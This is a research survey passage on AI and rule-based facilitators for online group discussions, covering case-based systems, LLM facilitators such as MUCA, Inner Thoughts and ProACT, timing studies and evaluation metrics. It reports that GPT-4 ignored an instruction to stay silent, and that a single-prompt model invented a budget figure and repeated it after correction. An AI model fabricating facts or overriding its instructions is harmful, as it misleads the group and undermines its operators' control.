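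Help desks offer a more useful model for handling unforeseen problems. Watson and Marir describe CBR-Express, a commercial program that searches for past faults similar to the one a customer reports. If it can't find a good enough match, it can save the whole consultation as an unresolved case. An administrator later finds out what the solution was and adds it to the store. A facilitation program could likewise pass an unfamiliar situation to a person and save that person's response as a new case.

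Cases can also make a recommendation easier to explain, because the program can show a human facilitator the earlier discussion behind its advice. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues cite a study in which people often found such explanations more convincing than the alternatives. Showing the earlier discussion to participants would be riskier, since it could expose what other people said in confidence.

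### Attempts to use cases in discussions

PERSUADER, an early relative of these systems, combined case-based reasoning with decision theory to help unions and employers settle labor disputes, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute. It acted as a mediator, and a mediator who proposes terms gets more involved in the content of a discussion than a facilitator normally should.

The work closest to facilitation comes from researchers associated with D-Agree and COLLAGREE. Yang, Ito and Gu (2019) used case-based reasoning to model a human facilitator's behavior in *Toward machine learning-based facilitation for online discussion in crowd-scale deliberation*, and reported preliminary results they considered encouraging.

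Gu and colleagues concentrated on retrieval. An earlier version of their system compared discussions by counting issues, ideas and arguments, which doesn't show how the contributions connect. Three separate answers to a question count as three ideas, and so does one answer that two people then build on, although the second group has explored its idea more deeply. The 2019 version therefore compares the IBIS trees. It treats two contributions as similar if they are of the same type and equally far from the main question, and divides the number of features the trees share by the total number in both.

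The test used nine made-up discussions, seven in the store and two as new cases. Both methods found the closest match each time, but only the tree method could tell apart two stored discussions with identical counts. The results showed that the program could distinguish discussions by their structure, but they couldn't show whether structure is a good guide to what a facilitator should do. Each stored solution recorded only whether the discussion needed an intervention.

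The next version, *A Case-based Reasoning Approach for Supporting Facilitation in Online Discussions*, drew its suggestions from annotated real discussions, and experiments supported the validity of those suggestions. Gu writes that the framework stores a new case only after verification. In 2021, Gu still listed evaluation in a real online forum as future work, so the research doesn't establish that groups share more information or make better decisions with a case-based facilitator.

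McLaren, Wegerif and colleagues (2009), in *Are Your Students Working Creatively Together?*, tested a classroom program called DOCE on discussions that students build from linked boxes containing, for example, claims or questions. A teacher chooses an interesting passage, and DOCE searches for others with similar links and wording. The teacher then decides whether to step in.

The researchers used 60 examples from 14 discussions. Thirty showed "widening", where a student brings in a new perspective, and 30 showed "deepening", where students develop the reasons for an existing one. The researchers used each example to search the other discussions. Searching with the best widening example found 93% of the passages that people had marked, and 59% of the results were correct. The best deepening example found about 80%, with 52% correct, but the average deepening example found only 42%, with 27%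 correct.

McLaren and colleagues argue that the best results matter most, because teachers would search only with the best examples. That is reasonable, but the researchers chose those examples by their scores on the same discussions, so the examples would probably do less well on new ones. The gap between the best and average results also shows that performance depends heavily on which cases are stored. Searches with three-post examples took less than five seconds, but some with five-post examples took more than an hour, which is too slow for live use.

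### When the closest case is a bad guide

The program always retrieves the closest case in the store, even if that case is a poor match. If the library case were missing, the program would retrieve the parking case with a score of 0.59 and recommend a public question. Someone can prevent this by setting a minimum score, but the program will still give bad advice if the minimum is too low and will rarely give any if it is too high.

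A high similarity score can also be misleading. Two discussions about parking may use mostly the same words even though one group is stuck because it lacks a fact and the other because two members dislike each other. Aamodt and Plaza distinguish this surface similarity from deeper similarity in what the features mean. A program can detect the deeper kind only if it has background knowledge about the subject. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues add that the most similar case may not be the easiest to adapt, so some systems also estimate how much work it would take to adapt each case.

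Other failures come from unrecorded facts. Suppose the library facilitator had known both silent members for years, and one answered for that reason. The transcript wouldn't show this, so no choice of weights could account for it. The program would send D and E a similar message, but they wouldn't know the sender and might ignore it, as some people ignored private prompts in the experiment by Do and colleagues.

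Stored cases also preserve the habits of the facilitators they came from. Gu proposes accumulating cases partly to reduce human bias, since they could give facilitators a common standard. But if past facilitators mostly invited confident people to speak, a system that reuses the closest case will often recommend doing the same. Adding more cases from the same facilitators won't correct this, and it slows the search. Deleting old cases speeds up the search, but Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues warn that a program may lose its only example of how to handle a rare problem.

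## Why fixed responses fit a changing discussion poorly

With both templates and stored cases, someone wrote the response before the current discussion began. By the time a program sends it, the group may have changed the subject or already answered the question.

A facilitation program can be rigid in four ways. It can have fixed categories for what people write, fixed wording for its replies, fixed times for sending them, and no memory of what the group has already done. Each problem needs its own remedy. Better wording, for example, doesn't stop a message from arriving at the wrong moment.

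### Categories, wording, timing and memory

Suppose a resident in the invented Mill Street discussion writes, "Could we wait for the council's traffic count before we decide?" None of D-Agree's four labels (issue, idea, pro and con) fits this suggestion about procedure. If the classifier labels it an idea, the agent may ask whether anyone else agrees. A human facilitator would probably ask when the count is due.

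The designers could add a category for procedure, but they would have to label new training examples and write new templates. The extra category would also make classification harder.

Fixed wording soon becomes repetitive. If a program picks at random from ten suitable templates each time it replies to an idea, the chance that it repeats a template within five replies is 1 − (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / 10⁵, or about 70%.

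Most of the evidence on how people react to repetition comes from chatbots that talk to one person. *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents* found that seven of the 20 studies it reviewed identified repetitive content as a key area for improvement. Some users were bored, and some felt that continuing would do them no further good. People have less time to get bored in a one-hour meeting than in D-Agree's consultations, which run for weeks.

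People's expectations have also risen. Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, gave 24 young Australians a chatbot called MYLO for four weeks in late 2023. MYLO looks for key terms in what a user types and picks a prewritten question, such as "What do you do when you feel nervous?" Participants said they had expected it to work like ChatGPT, which had come out a year earlier. The 13 who stayed to the end still reported much less distress about their problems. Some of them might have felt better anyway, since there was no comparison group, but a program may still be useful even if its wording disappoints users.

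Fixed timing has been harder to study, because a transcript doesn't show when people would have welcomed a message that nobody sent. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants chat by text in groups of two to four about either a research topic or plans for a trip or event. Afterward, participants wrote factual messages that could have helped their group. Each member then marked the best place in the transcript for each message and the range of acceptable places.

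The best places were spread across the whole conversation. On average they fell almost exactly halfway through, and the middle half fell between 27% and 73% of the way through. A typical acceptable range was only about six turns long, or roughly a tenth of the conversation. Members of the same group all chose the same best place for 30% of the messages, though they usually agreed on at least one acceptable place.

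When Wang and colleagues placed messages at random turns, about 26% of the placements were acceptable to at least one member. When the whole group shared an acceptable place for a message, random placement found one less than 8% of the time. These results suggest how well a timer would do if it ignored what people were saying. However, the study covered only factual contributions, and some facilitation messages depend much less on the conversation. A timer is the right way to send a warning that five minutes remain, for example.

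The fourth problem is that these systems usually remember only part of the discussion. D-Agree keeps a tree of everyone's posts, and counting programs keep a total for each person, but neither record is enough to tell whether the group has settled a question. Suppose D, the baker, explains that the Mill Street shops get their deliveries on weekdays, and C withdraws the objection to a weekend closure. Ten minutes later A, who has skimmed the chat, asks, "What about deliveries?" The agent may label this an issue and ask the group how to solve it, although D answered it a few posts earlier.

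A program can also fail to detect the effects of its own messages. Griffin's *Adaptive Structuration Theory*, a textbook chapter on the work of the communication researcher Scott Poole, gives the hypothetical example of Lauren, a student who seems hesitant to speak. When a classmate asks for her opinion, she gives it and is grateful, but in later classes she is even quieter. Griffin bases the example on real classes and on Poole's finding that speaking up for a reticent member can backfire. Lauren may have learned to wait for an invitation. A program that prompts whoever has written least would keep inviting her, and a rising word count would make the invitations look successful.

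### Five phases and a chain of prompts

Dong and colleagues designed a successor to the D-Agree agent to address several of these problems. They thought that the original's messages sounded unnatural and that it did too little for shy participants, since it could only reply to existing posts. The new agent uses GPT-3.5, an LLM from OpenAI, to write its messages and divides the discussion into five phases, each with its own aim.

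| Phase | What the agent asks for | What it brings forward |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-breaking | Self-introductions | Nothing |
| Divergence | Ideas about the topic | Nothing |
| Convergence | Arguments for and against the ideas | A summary of the ideas |
| Decision | Votes for the best ideas | A summary of the ideas |
| Final | Closing opinions | The result of the vote |

At the start of each phase, the agent announces the change and explains what kind of post is welcome, which gives people something to respond to even when nobody has posted. It then replies to individual posts and encourages others to write similar ones.

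The designers use a chain of prompts to produce a message with GPT-3.5. The output of one prompt becomes part of the next. At the start of the convergence phase, the chain has three steps.

1. The program gives the model the posts from the divergence phase and asks it to summarize and classify the ideas in them.
2. It gives the model this summary and asks it to choose one idea and write one advantage and one disadvantage, in no more than 20 words.
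3. It gives the model these two arguments and asks for a message of up to 50 words that uses them as an example and encourages participants to add their own.

When the agent later replies to someone, its prompt includes the arguments people have already made and an instruction to give a different one in at most ten words. This prompt and the summaries give the agent a simple kind of memory. But if a summary leaves out an idea, the agent can't choose it as its example, and participants who rely on the summary may forget it too.

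The chain also makes the agent a contributor to the content of the discussion. The original agent asked people for merits and drawbacks, while the new one chooses an idea and writes some of its merits and drawbacks itself. The example it gives is the kind of sample answer that Robichaux advised facilitators not to offer.

### Polished templates against a new agent

Dong and colleagues compared their agent with the original in two ways. The first was a questionnaire that showed people examples of each agent's messages. Respondents rated how natural, varied and easy to understand the messages were, from 1 to 10. They also rated whether the agent seemed to speak on its own initiative and whether they would want to follow its instructions. Most respondents were first-year students at one university, and several were older students from another.

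The new agent scored much higher on average, and the differences were statistically significant. The result for initiative is unsurprising, because the new agent opens each phase with a message, whereas the original only replies. The researchers do not state in the text how many people answered.

They also calculated two automatic scores, adding a third version to this comparison. For this version, they asked GPT-3.5 to improve any of the original agent's templates that were not fluent enough. The agent otherwise stayed the same, so this version comes close to testing whether a rule-based facilitator needs only better wording.

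The first score, distinct-1, measures variety by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. (Strictly, it counts tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.) The question "What can we do to solve it?" has seven words, all different, so its score is 7/7, or 1. If an agent sends the question twice, the score falls to 7/14, or 0.5, and after ten times it is 0.1. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used this measure in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* because the chatbots of the time tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know."

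The other score is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which measures how predictable the wording is. As Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, a program hides one token of a sentence and has a language model estimate the probability of that token from all the others. It repeats this for every token and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens in W)

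For a sentence of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the score is −0.69 − 1.39 − 0.22, or −2.30. Scores closer to zero mean more predictable wording, which usually sounds more natural.

The table gives the results. Its last column divides each likelihood score by the average sentence length.

| Version | Tokens per sentence | Distinct-1 | Likelihood score | Likelihood per token |
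|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 21.72 | 0.1016 | −44.14 | −2.03 |
| Original agent, polished templates | 24.48 | 0.1206 | −43.78 | −1.79 |
| New agent with phases | 21.11 | 0.2134 | −36.08 | −1.71 |

Polishing the templates with GPT-3.5 changed both reported scores only slightly. Distinct-1 rose by about 0.02, while the new agent's score was more than twice the original's. The likelihood score improved by 0.36 with polishing and by 8.06 with the new agent. Dong and colleagues conclude that the polished templates were still relatively unnatural and lacked variety.

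The conclusion about variety makes sense because the model rewrote the templates only once, before any discussion, and was allowed to leave fluent ones unchanged. The agent still had a fixed set of messages and could not adapt them to what people wrote.

The conclusion about naturalness is less certain because the likelihood score is a sum over tokens. Each extra token usually makes the score more negative, so longer sentences tend to score worse, and the polished templates were the longest of the three. When the score is calculated per token, polishing accounts for about three-quarters of the new agent's improvement over the original. GPT-3.5 probably did make the templates sound more natural, but much of that gain did not show in the raw score.

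Distinct-1 has its own problem with length. A longer text repeats more words, if only common ones such as "the" and "you", so its score falls even when the writing is just as varied. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, note that psychologists ran into this problem decades ago when they used the same ratio to study children's speech. They propose a corrected score:

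EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

Here N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different words expected if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. In a comparison of ten methods for generating chatbot replies, the corrected score correlated slightly better with human ratings of variety than distinct-1 did (0.70 against 0.67 on one data set and 0.60 against 0.56 on another).

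Dong and colleagues report average sentence length but not the total amount of text behind each score. If their sample from the new agent was shorter, that explains some of its advantage in variety. A doubling is large enough that sample length may not explain all of it, but the exact size of the difference means little.

The likelihood score can also be too high for rare words. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) show in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that words missing from a model's vocabulary get inflated scores. The model processes such a word in pieces, and when the program hides one piece, the others make it easier to predict. They propose hiding the later pieces of the word as well.

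Even perfect versions of these scores would not measure whether a message suits the discussion. "What can we do to solve it?" is natural Japanese or English even when the group has just solved the problem. An agent could also score well on variety by rewording the same unhelpful question each time.

### What the comparison could not separate

Unlike the original, the new agent has phases and uses an LLM to compose messages from people's posts. Either change could increase variety. A message asking for introductions would use different words from one asking for votes even if a person had written both in advance. Separating the two effects would have required a version with five phases and ordinary templates. The questionnaire is even harder to interpret because it left out the polished templates.

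More importantly, nobody compared the agents in live discussions. The respondents judged sample messages without needing to reach a decision with anyone. Someone who says they would follow an agent's instructions may ignore them when busy.

Dong and colleagues conclude that their agent "has a great advantage in promoting participants with different characteristics" to join in, but they did not measure participation, so they have no evidence that shy people wrote more. The ice-breaking phase might well help, since introducing oneself is easier than defending an opinion. But the design described in the paper has no step for finding out who is still silent.

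Unlike the original, the agent can't identify whether a post is an issue, idea, pro or con, and sorts posts only by the phase in which they appeared. This avoids forcing a suggestion about procedure into the wrong category, but the phases are also a fixed scheme. If someone raises an objection during the divergence phase, it goes into the material that the model is supposed to summarize as ideas. The model may still recognize it as an objection, but the program has no separate check. The researchers suggest adding other language models trained to label posts.

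### When the clock moves the group on

The agent changes phase after a set time or a set number of posts. It can't combine the two, and neither measures whether the group is ready for the next phase.

This could go wrong in the Mill Street discussion. The ice-breaking phase might help, since D would probably mention running the bakery. In the divergence phase, B proposes the weekend closure and C objects as before. When the convergence phase starts, the model might choose B's idea and write that children could cross safely but shops might miss their deliveries. The group would then hear C's mistaken objection again, this time from the facilitator. If D types slowly and corrects it only after time runs out, the agent will already be asking for votes.

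A human facilitator could delay the vote and return to the arguments. The agent's design has no step for going back. Using a newer model could improve the agent's messages but would not add this step.

Real groups often don't follow a set order. For much of the twentieth century, researchers believed that groups making decisions passed through the same sequence: getting oriented, arguing, coming together, working out the details, and enjoying their agreement. Poole followed 47 decisions by 29 groups outside the laboratory, and according to Griffin, only a quarter of the groups kept to the sequence. Computer support doesn't seem to produce a single order either. *Decision Development in Computer‐Assisted Group Decision Making* compares groups that used meeting software with groups that followed the same procedures by hand and groups that had no set procedure. It identifies seven paths to a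 decision, differing in the order and number of phases.

These findings describe how groups behave, but a facilitator may have good reason to want them to behave differently. Early in his research, Poole thought the standard sequence was "a logically ideal format for decision making", even though most groups departed from it. Asking for ideas before criticism can protect a half-formed suggestion, and announcing each phase lets everyone know what to contribute. The main problem with the agent's phases is therefore that they end at a fixed limit. Groups that take different paths will be ready to vote at different times, so the limit will come too early for some and too late for others.

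Using an LLM doesn't by itself make a facilitator adaptive. In the agent that Dong and colleagues built, the model adapts its wording to people's posts, but the designers fixed the phases, their order and the rule for moving from one to the next. Alsobay and colleagues likewise ran their LLM facilitator on a 90-second timer.

Designers could instead let the model choose when to post, but current models often choose badly. Wang and colleagues also gave 15 models the messages participants had written and showed them the conversations one turn at a time. At each turn, a model had to decide whether to post the message, and each decision was final. The models chose a place that some participant considered best only 19.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they could read the whole conversation first. People who had not been in the conversations did slightly better than the models on the turn-by-turn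 task, at 23.7%.

The models' mistakes were mostly placing messages too early. About 46% of their placements came before any participant would have accepted the message, and only 1% came too late for everyone. Letting the models see five turns ahead raised their accuracy to only 22.4%. Wang and colleagues found that 92.8% of the models' written justifications for speaking argued only that the message was relevant at that point, while 0.14% explicitly considered waiting for a later point.

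## How an LLM facilitator decides when to speak and what to say

In the timing test by Wang and colleagues, the models received a finished message and only had to choose where in the discussion to put it. A facilitator in a live discussion also has to decide whether a message is needed, choose what kind, and write it while people keep typing. Designers order these decisions differently, and the order affects which mistakes the program makes.

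### Scoring first, writing second

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues built the facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* for groups of three strangers, who used a text chat to choose among candidates for a university post in a hidden profile task. The program uses OpenAI's GPT-5 both as an evaluator, which scores the possible interventions, and as a generator, which writes the message.

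1. Every 10 seconds, the program checks whether a participant has posted anything new. If nobody has, it does nothing.
2. If there is a new post, the evaluator receives the transcript and scores a summary, a nudge and a devil's advocate message from 0 to 100, with a short justification for each score.
3. The program takes the highest of the three scores. If it is 70 or less, the program stays silent until someone posts again.
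4. If the score is above 70, the generator writes a message of that kind, using the conversation so far.
5. Before sending the message, the program checks the chat once more. If someone has posted in the meantime, it throws the draft away and returns to the scoring step with the longer transcript.

The evaluator's prompt defines a score of 80 to 100 as a strong need, 60 to 70 as a moderate one, 40 to 50 as neutral, and 10 to 30 as counterproductive. A moderate need is therefore never enough to make the program speak. The prompt also lists cues for each score.

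| Intervention | Cues that raise the score | Cues that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several subjects under discussion at once; people repeating points or asking what the group has covered | A recent summary; a single, well-understood issue |
| Nudge | One or two people dominating; someone silent for the last 8 to 10 lines; talk that drifts or stalls; someone who has made only general remarks | A recent nudge; useful posts from everyone; fewer than five messages so far |
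| Devil's advocate | Quick agreement without alternatives or objections | A recent challenge; open disagreement; no concrete proposal yet |

A rule-based facilitator could detect many of these cues, and a simple counter would check some of them, such as the number of lines since someone last wrote, more reliably than a language model. The model is more useful for cues such as agreement without alternatives, which a word count can't detect.

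Córdova and colleagues checked the threshold on pilot conversations, aiming for a facilitator that neither interrupted productive exchanges nor ignored a silent member. They acknowledge that the threshold could rest on better evidence. The program also compares scores for different actions directly, but an 85 for a summary may not represent the same benefit as an 85 for a nudge.

In the experiment, the facilitator spoke quite often. Conversations averaged 26.5 messages and typically lasted under eight minutes, yet almost every participant saw a summary. When the facilitator addressed the whole group, 76% of participants also saw a devil's advocate message and 59% saw a nudge. When each member had a private facilitator, the figures were 56% and 22%. Part of this gap exists because everyone in a group sees a public nudge, even one meant for a single person.

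The final check keeps the program from posting a reply after the conversation has moved on. But the median gap between messages was only 14 seconds, and the generator has to finish within that gap. With a slow model and a lively group, the program could discard one draft after another and speak mostly during lulls.

The prompt lists a stalled conversation as a reason for a nudge, but the evaluator runs only after a new post. If everyone stops writing, the program can't respond until someone posts again.

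### What the generator may write

The generator's instructions limit each message to 75 words. A summary gives the number of facts the group has mentioned and lists them by candidate. A nudge invites one member, by name, to add something. A devil's advocate message names the group's current favorite and gives strong reasons for choosing a rival.

The prompt instructs the model not to invent ratings or suggest that some criteria matter more than others. It also instructs the model to sound natural and not to mention what type of intervention it is making, so members may mistake a routine objection for a considered opinion about the candidates.

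The researchers hid the candidates' ratings from the generator but told it which subjects each member had private information about, something few real facilitators know. In the group version, for example, the prompt specified which participant knew about mentorship and teaching. The program could therefore direct questions on a subject to the member who had information about it, and this may have contributed to the better decisions of the groups it facilitated.

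### The street closure, scored

Suppose this facilitator joins the invented Mill Street discussion. So far the chat contains A's question, B's proposal to close the street at weekends, C's objection about deliveries and B's sarcastic reply. The evaluator might score a summary 10, a nudge 30 and a devil's advocate message 20. D and E have written nothing, but the prompt advises against nudging before the fifth message, and the program stays silent.

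A then writes, "So the vans come before ten and we close the street after that?" C answers, "All right, if the shops can manage." B adds, "Settled, then." The shops get their deliveries on weekdays, which only D knows, so the group has just accepted a restriction it doesn't need.

The evaluator might now score the summary at 40, the nudge at 90 and the devil's advocate message at 80. The last two pass the threshold, and the program uses the nudge because it has the higher score. The generator has to choose one person to nudge. If it picks D, it might write, "D, we haven't heard from you yet. Is there anything about the street or the shops that we should know before deciding?"

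D never sees the generator's message if A posts "Who will write to the council?" while the generator is working. The program scores the chat again, now with eight posts, and will probably write something similar. If nobody posts before it finishes, D sees the new message and can mention the weekday deliveries.

E's silence should raise the score for another nudge, but the nudge the group has just had should lower it. If the evaluator scores it 60, E has to wait. If the generator had picked E first, E would have had to answer in front of B, and the fact about deliveries would have come out later or not at all. In the private version, D and E would each have their own facilitator and could both get a message at once, so there would be no need to choose between them.

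The model is more likely than D-Agree's classifier to detect B's sarcasm, but none of the three interventions addresses rudeness. The evaluator could detect that B was putting people off and still have no suitable score to raise.

### Timers, direct requests and ranked strategies

A timer like the 90-second one that Alsobay and colleagues used avoids this scoring, but its messages arrive whether or not the group needs them. In another simple design, the program speaks only when someone addresses it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, object that people planning something together would have to keep prompting the program, which disrupts the conversation. A more serious problem for facilitation is that a group that has agreed too early doesn't know it needs help, so nobody on Mill Street would have asked for any.

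A program could instead try to predict who will speak next and join in when its own turn comes. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on recorded group chats. GPT-4o correctly named the next speaker about 70% of the time when a message was addressed to a particular person, but only 12% of the time when anyone could reply, which is about the same as guessing. In those chats, 95% of messages were open to anyone.

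MUCA, a group-chat assistant from Microsoft, uses both direct requests and regular checks to decide when to speak. In *Multi-User Chat Assistant (MUCA)*, Mao, Ting and colleagues (2024) point out that a chatbot with one user only has to decide what to say, while one in a group also has to decide when to speak and to whom. *GroupGPT* (2026), which presents a later assistant, credits MUCA as the first to formalize these three decisions.

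MUCA has seven strategies. By default they rank in this order, although the order can change during a conversation:

1. Answer someone who has addressed the program.
2. Summarize, once enough people have joined in since the last summary.
3. Encourage a quiet member.
4. Introduce a new subtopic when the group has finished with the current one or lost interest.
5. Help resolve a conflict when the group has settled no further subtopics for some time.
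6. Offer a suggestion when the conversation is stuck or the program has been silent for a while.
7. Keep silent.

The program uses the highest-ranked strategy whose condition holds. It answers direct requests immediately and checks the conditions for the other strategies after every three messages in a group of four, or every six in a group of eight. Checking less often saves computing power, but Mao and colleagues found that the program then sometimes missed the best moment to speak.

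The rule for quiet members is more cautious than the z-score rule that Do and colleagues used. A person counts as quiet only if they have written far fewer and shorter messages than average over a long stretch of the conversation and have also written very little recently. This makes the program less likely to prompt someone who has only paused to think.

Mao and colleagues compared MUCA with GPT-4 given a single prompt that described several strategies, including silence. Two groups of four people used both programs on two planning tasks. GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to keep silent and replied at every check. In 9 of 16 responses, participants said it spoke too much. Nobody said this about MUCA, though some thought it spoke too rarely.

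Results from eight people and a 2023 model are weak evidence about current systems, but MUCA's design still offers a useful lesson. MUCA stays silent by default when no other condition holds, so its silence doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to say nothing.

In the same comparison, the single-prompt version made up a budget for an event, and a participant named Bob corrected it. When someone else asked about the budget later, the single-prompt version repeated its invented figure, while MUCA suggested that Bob probably knew the answer. Referring a question to the right member helps the group pool its knowledge and keeps the facilitator from adding false information.

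### Drafting messages before deciding whether to post them

MUCA and the program by Córdova and colleagues choose a kind of intervention before they write the message, and they post the message even if it is poor. Mao and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest drafting a message for every kind of intervention and comparing the drafts.

The Inner Thoughts system that Liu and colleagues built first writes short candidate messages, called "thoughts", without immediately posting them. It writes new ones whenever someone posts and after 10 seconds of silence. It bases them on the recent conversation and on stored notes related to the latest message.

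The model then rates each candidate from 1 to 5. The criteria come from a study in which 24 people chatted in groups of three, then went through the transcripts and explained why they had spoken or held back. Relevance came up most often, with 77 mentions. Participants also considered whether they could fill a gap in the group's knowledge and whether they should leave room for others. The rating prompt requires reasons against posting as well as for it, because Liu and colleagues found that this reduced inflated scores.

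The score takes into account how certain the model is about its rating:

score = 1.02ᵏ × [1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)]

Here p(1) is the probability the model gives to a rating of 1, and so on, and k is the number of steps since the program last spoke. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for a 2, 0.3 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5. The part in brackets is 0.2 + 0.9 + 2.0 + 0.5, or 3.6. If the program has been silent for ten steps, the score rises to 3.6 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 4.39.

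Liu and colleagues set a threshold of 3.59 for an "active" version and 4.09 for a "selective" one. The selective version would at first hold back the message in this example, but would post it after ten steps of silence even though the message was no better. Letting silence count makes sense for a companion that should seem present, but a facilitator has no such reason to speak, so designers who borrow the method should probably leave that factor out.

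More helpfully, the program keeps unused candidates and can post them later if the conversation returns to their subject. This lets it wait, an option the models in the timing test almost never considered, although each rating still concerns only the present moment.

To test the system, Liu and colleagues generated 100 conversations among AI characters, half with Inner Thoughts and half with next-speaker prediction. Ten people compared the conversations in pairs and preferred Inner Thoughts 82% of the time. This shows that the conversations looked natural, but the characters had no decision to make.

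Six pairs of people also chatted casually with three versions of the program. Six of the 12 participants liked the active version best, four preferred one that talked almost constantly, and two preferred the selective one. Seven rated the selective version worst, often because it seemed passive. People complained that MUCA's rival, by contrast, talked too much, perhaps because people working on a plan have less patience for chatter than people passing the time. A threshold that suits one kind of conversation may be wrong for another, and Liu and colleagues set theirs by trial and error.

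### Waiting for a named problem

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines eight "breakdowns" that can occur in a group: conflict, uncertainty, an underspecified plan, a forgotten constraint, drift away from the goal, a discussion that goes in circles, unbalanced participation and a risky commitment. After each message, an LLM checks for one of these. If it finds one that calls for help, the program selects a matching "skill", a short set of instructions for writing the response.

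Even when the program detects a breakdown, it is supposed to let the group sort the matter out if someone has already asked the necessary question. This restriction helps because a facilitator who repeats what a member has just said takes credit for the group's own work. In the Mill Street discussion, the program could classify B's "Settled, then" as a risky commitment or as a sign of unbalanced participation. The first classification would probably lead it to ask about the shops, and the second to invite D and E to speak.

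Yang and colleagues tested ProACT on 3,244 points in conversations, most of them from software discussions and meeting transcripts. Silence was labeled the correct response at half of these points. LLMs assigned most of the labels, and two doctoral students reviewed the unclear cases. Another LLM judged the results.

ProACT improved every measure for all five models. At the points labeled for silence, GPT-5.4 replied every time without ProACT and 39.3% of the time with it. This comparison overstates ProACT's benefit, because the plain model was asked for its next response, whereas ProACT included an explicit choice between speaking and staying silent.

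ProACT also stayed silent at roughly 28% of the points labeled for intervention (calculated from the rates Yang and colleagues report). The LLM judge accepted most of these silences because participants were already dealing with the problem.

Half the cases in this test need help. In a discussion that needs little help, the same error rates would make a larger share of the program's interventions unnecessary. If only 10 of 100 messages called for an intervention, the program would speak after about 7 of those 10 and about 35 of the other 90. Five out of six interventions would then be unnecessary by the benchmark's own labels. This estimate is rough, because some of the labels are debatable and a program that had just spoken might hold back the next time.

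The designs differ in what starts the decision and what settles it.

| Design | When it considers speaking | What makes it speak | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | At fixed intervals | The time is up | Interrupting a group that is doing well |
| On request | When someone addresses it | The request | Missing problems that the group hasn't noticed |
| Scored interventions | After a new post | A score above 70 | Missing a complete stall |
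| MUCA | Every few posts, or at once on request | The highest-ranked condition that holds | Missing a moment between checks |
| Inner Thoughts | After a new post or a 10-second pause | A candidate message above the threshold | Speaking because it has been silent for long |
| ProACT | After every post | A named breakdown that needs outside help | Finding breakdowns too often |

### Where experts and models would step in

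All of these tests need a standard for when a facilitator should have spoken. Tsirmpas and colleagues show how much the results depend on which standard a researcher picks. In their example, a facilitator named Marie runs a round of introductions. After Joe introduces himself, she writes, "Thank you Joe." After Peter introduces himself, she thanks him and mentions that another participant is on the line.

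Neither of Marie's messages is a needed intervention if the standard is preventing escalation, because nothing here is about to escalate. Both are if the standard is what a professional does, because Marie is the facilitator. A program trained on everything professionals write may therefore learn to say "thank you" after each contribution. If observers have to agree that someone should step in, the message that brings in the next participant counts, but the bare thank-you is doubtful.

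To study timing across different settings, the researchers put existing data sets into one format and called the collection PEFKI. It includes disputes between Wikipedia editors, Reddit threads, online consultations about regulations, public debates, radio and television programs, and conversations in which people share personal stories. Where facilitators are identified, they usually wrote about a third of the comments.

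Tsirmpas and colleagues drew 1,224 excerpts of six comments each for a survey, and 721 remained after participants flagged broken ones. Ten experts rated whether they would encourage something in the excerpt (for example, by asking a person to elaborate), discourage something (for example, by asking someone to stop making insults), or leave the discussion alone. Six openly available LLMs did the same task.

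Most experts chose not to intervene in a large majority of cases. A few intervened more often, mainly to encourage people. The experts sometimes disagreed because they focused on different parts of the excerpt. In one discussion, some wanted to reward the polite opening, while others wanted to calm the argument that followed.

The models intervened much more often than the experts and especially favored encouragement. In 36 excerpts, not one expert agreed with the majority of the models. The models chose encouragement in 52% of their ratings of these excerpts and leaving the discussion alone in only 6%. The experts chose leaving it alone in 61% of theirs and discouraging something in 30%. Several of these excerpts contained little more than greetings or a person telling a long story.

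The models also missed some hostility. In a thread about childcare, one user attacked another with a crude description of pregnancy. All ten experts and two of the models chose to discourage this. Three other models chose only to encourage the discussion, and one chose to do both. A facilitator with this weakness might respond to B's sarcasm about Mill Street by praising the lively discussion.

The experts' guidelines warned that participants may react badly to too many interventions, which could have made the experts more cautious. The models' main prompt had no such warning. The researchers later tried two prompts that included such a warning on part of the data, and the models' answers stayed broadly similar, so the missing warning is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the experts and the models.

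### Predicting when a facilitator will speak

In a narrower task, Tsirmpas and colleagues then showed the models a comment and up to three earlier ones, and asked whether a facilitator would speak next. They compared the LLMs with ModernBERT, a smaller language model that labels text instead of writing it. They gave the LLMs instructions but no examples, and trained the ModernBERT classifiers on past discussions.

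The classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. This is the same measure as the F score for D-Agree's classifier. It combines precision (how many predictions are right) with recall (how many real interventions the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ModernBERT did best on the Wikipedia disputes, where it found about 72% of the human facilitators' interventions, but only about 41% of the interventions it predicted had happened. It did worst on the consultations about regulations, where it found 49% of the interventions and 32% of its predictions were correct. A facilitator that followed these predictions would often speak when the human facilitator had stayed silent.

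The scores are even less impressive next to those of a program that always predicts an intervention. Its recall is 1, and its precision is the share *q* of cases in which a facilitator spoke, so its F1 is 2*q* / (1 + *q*). If facilitators speak in a third of cases, its F1 is 0.5. One of the six LLMs, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), behaved almost exactly like this program. The table compares OLMo 2 with ModernBERT, using one F1 score for predicting interventions and another for predicting silence.

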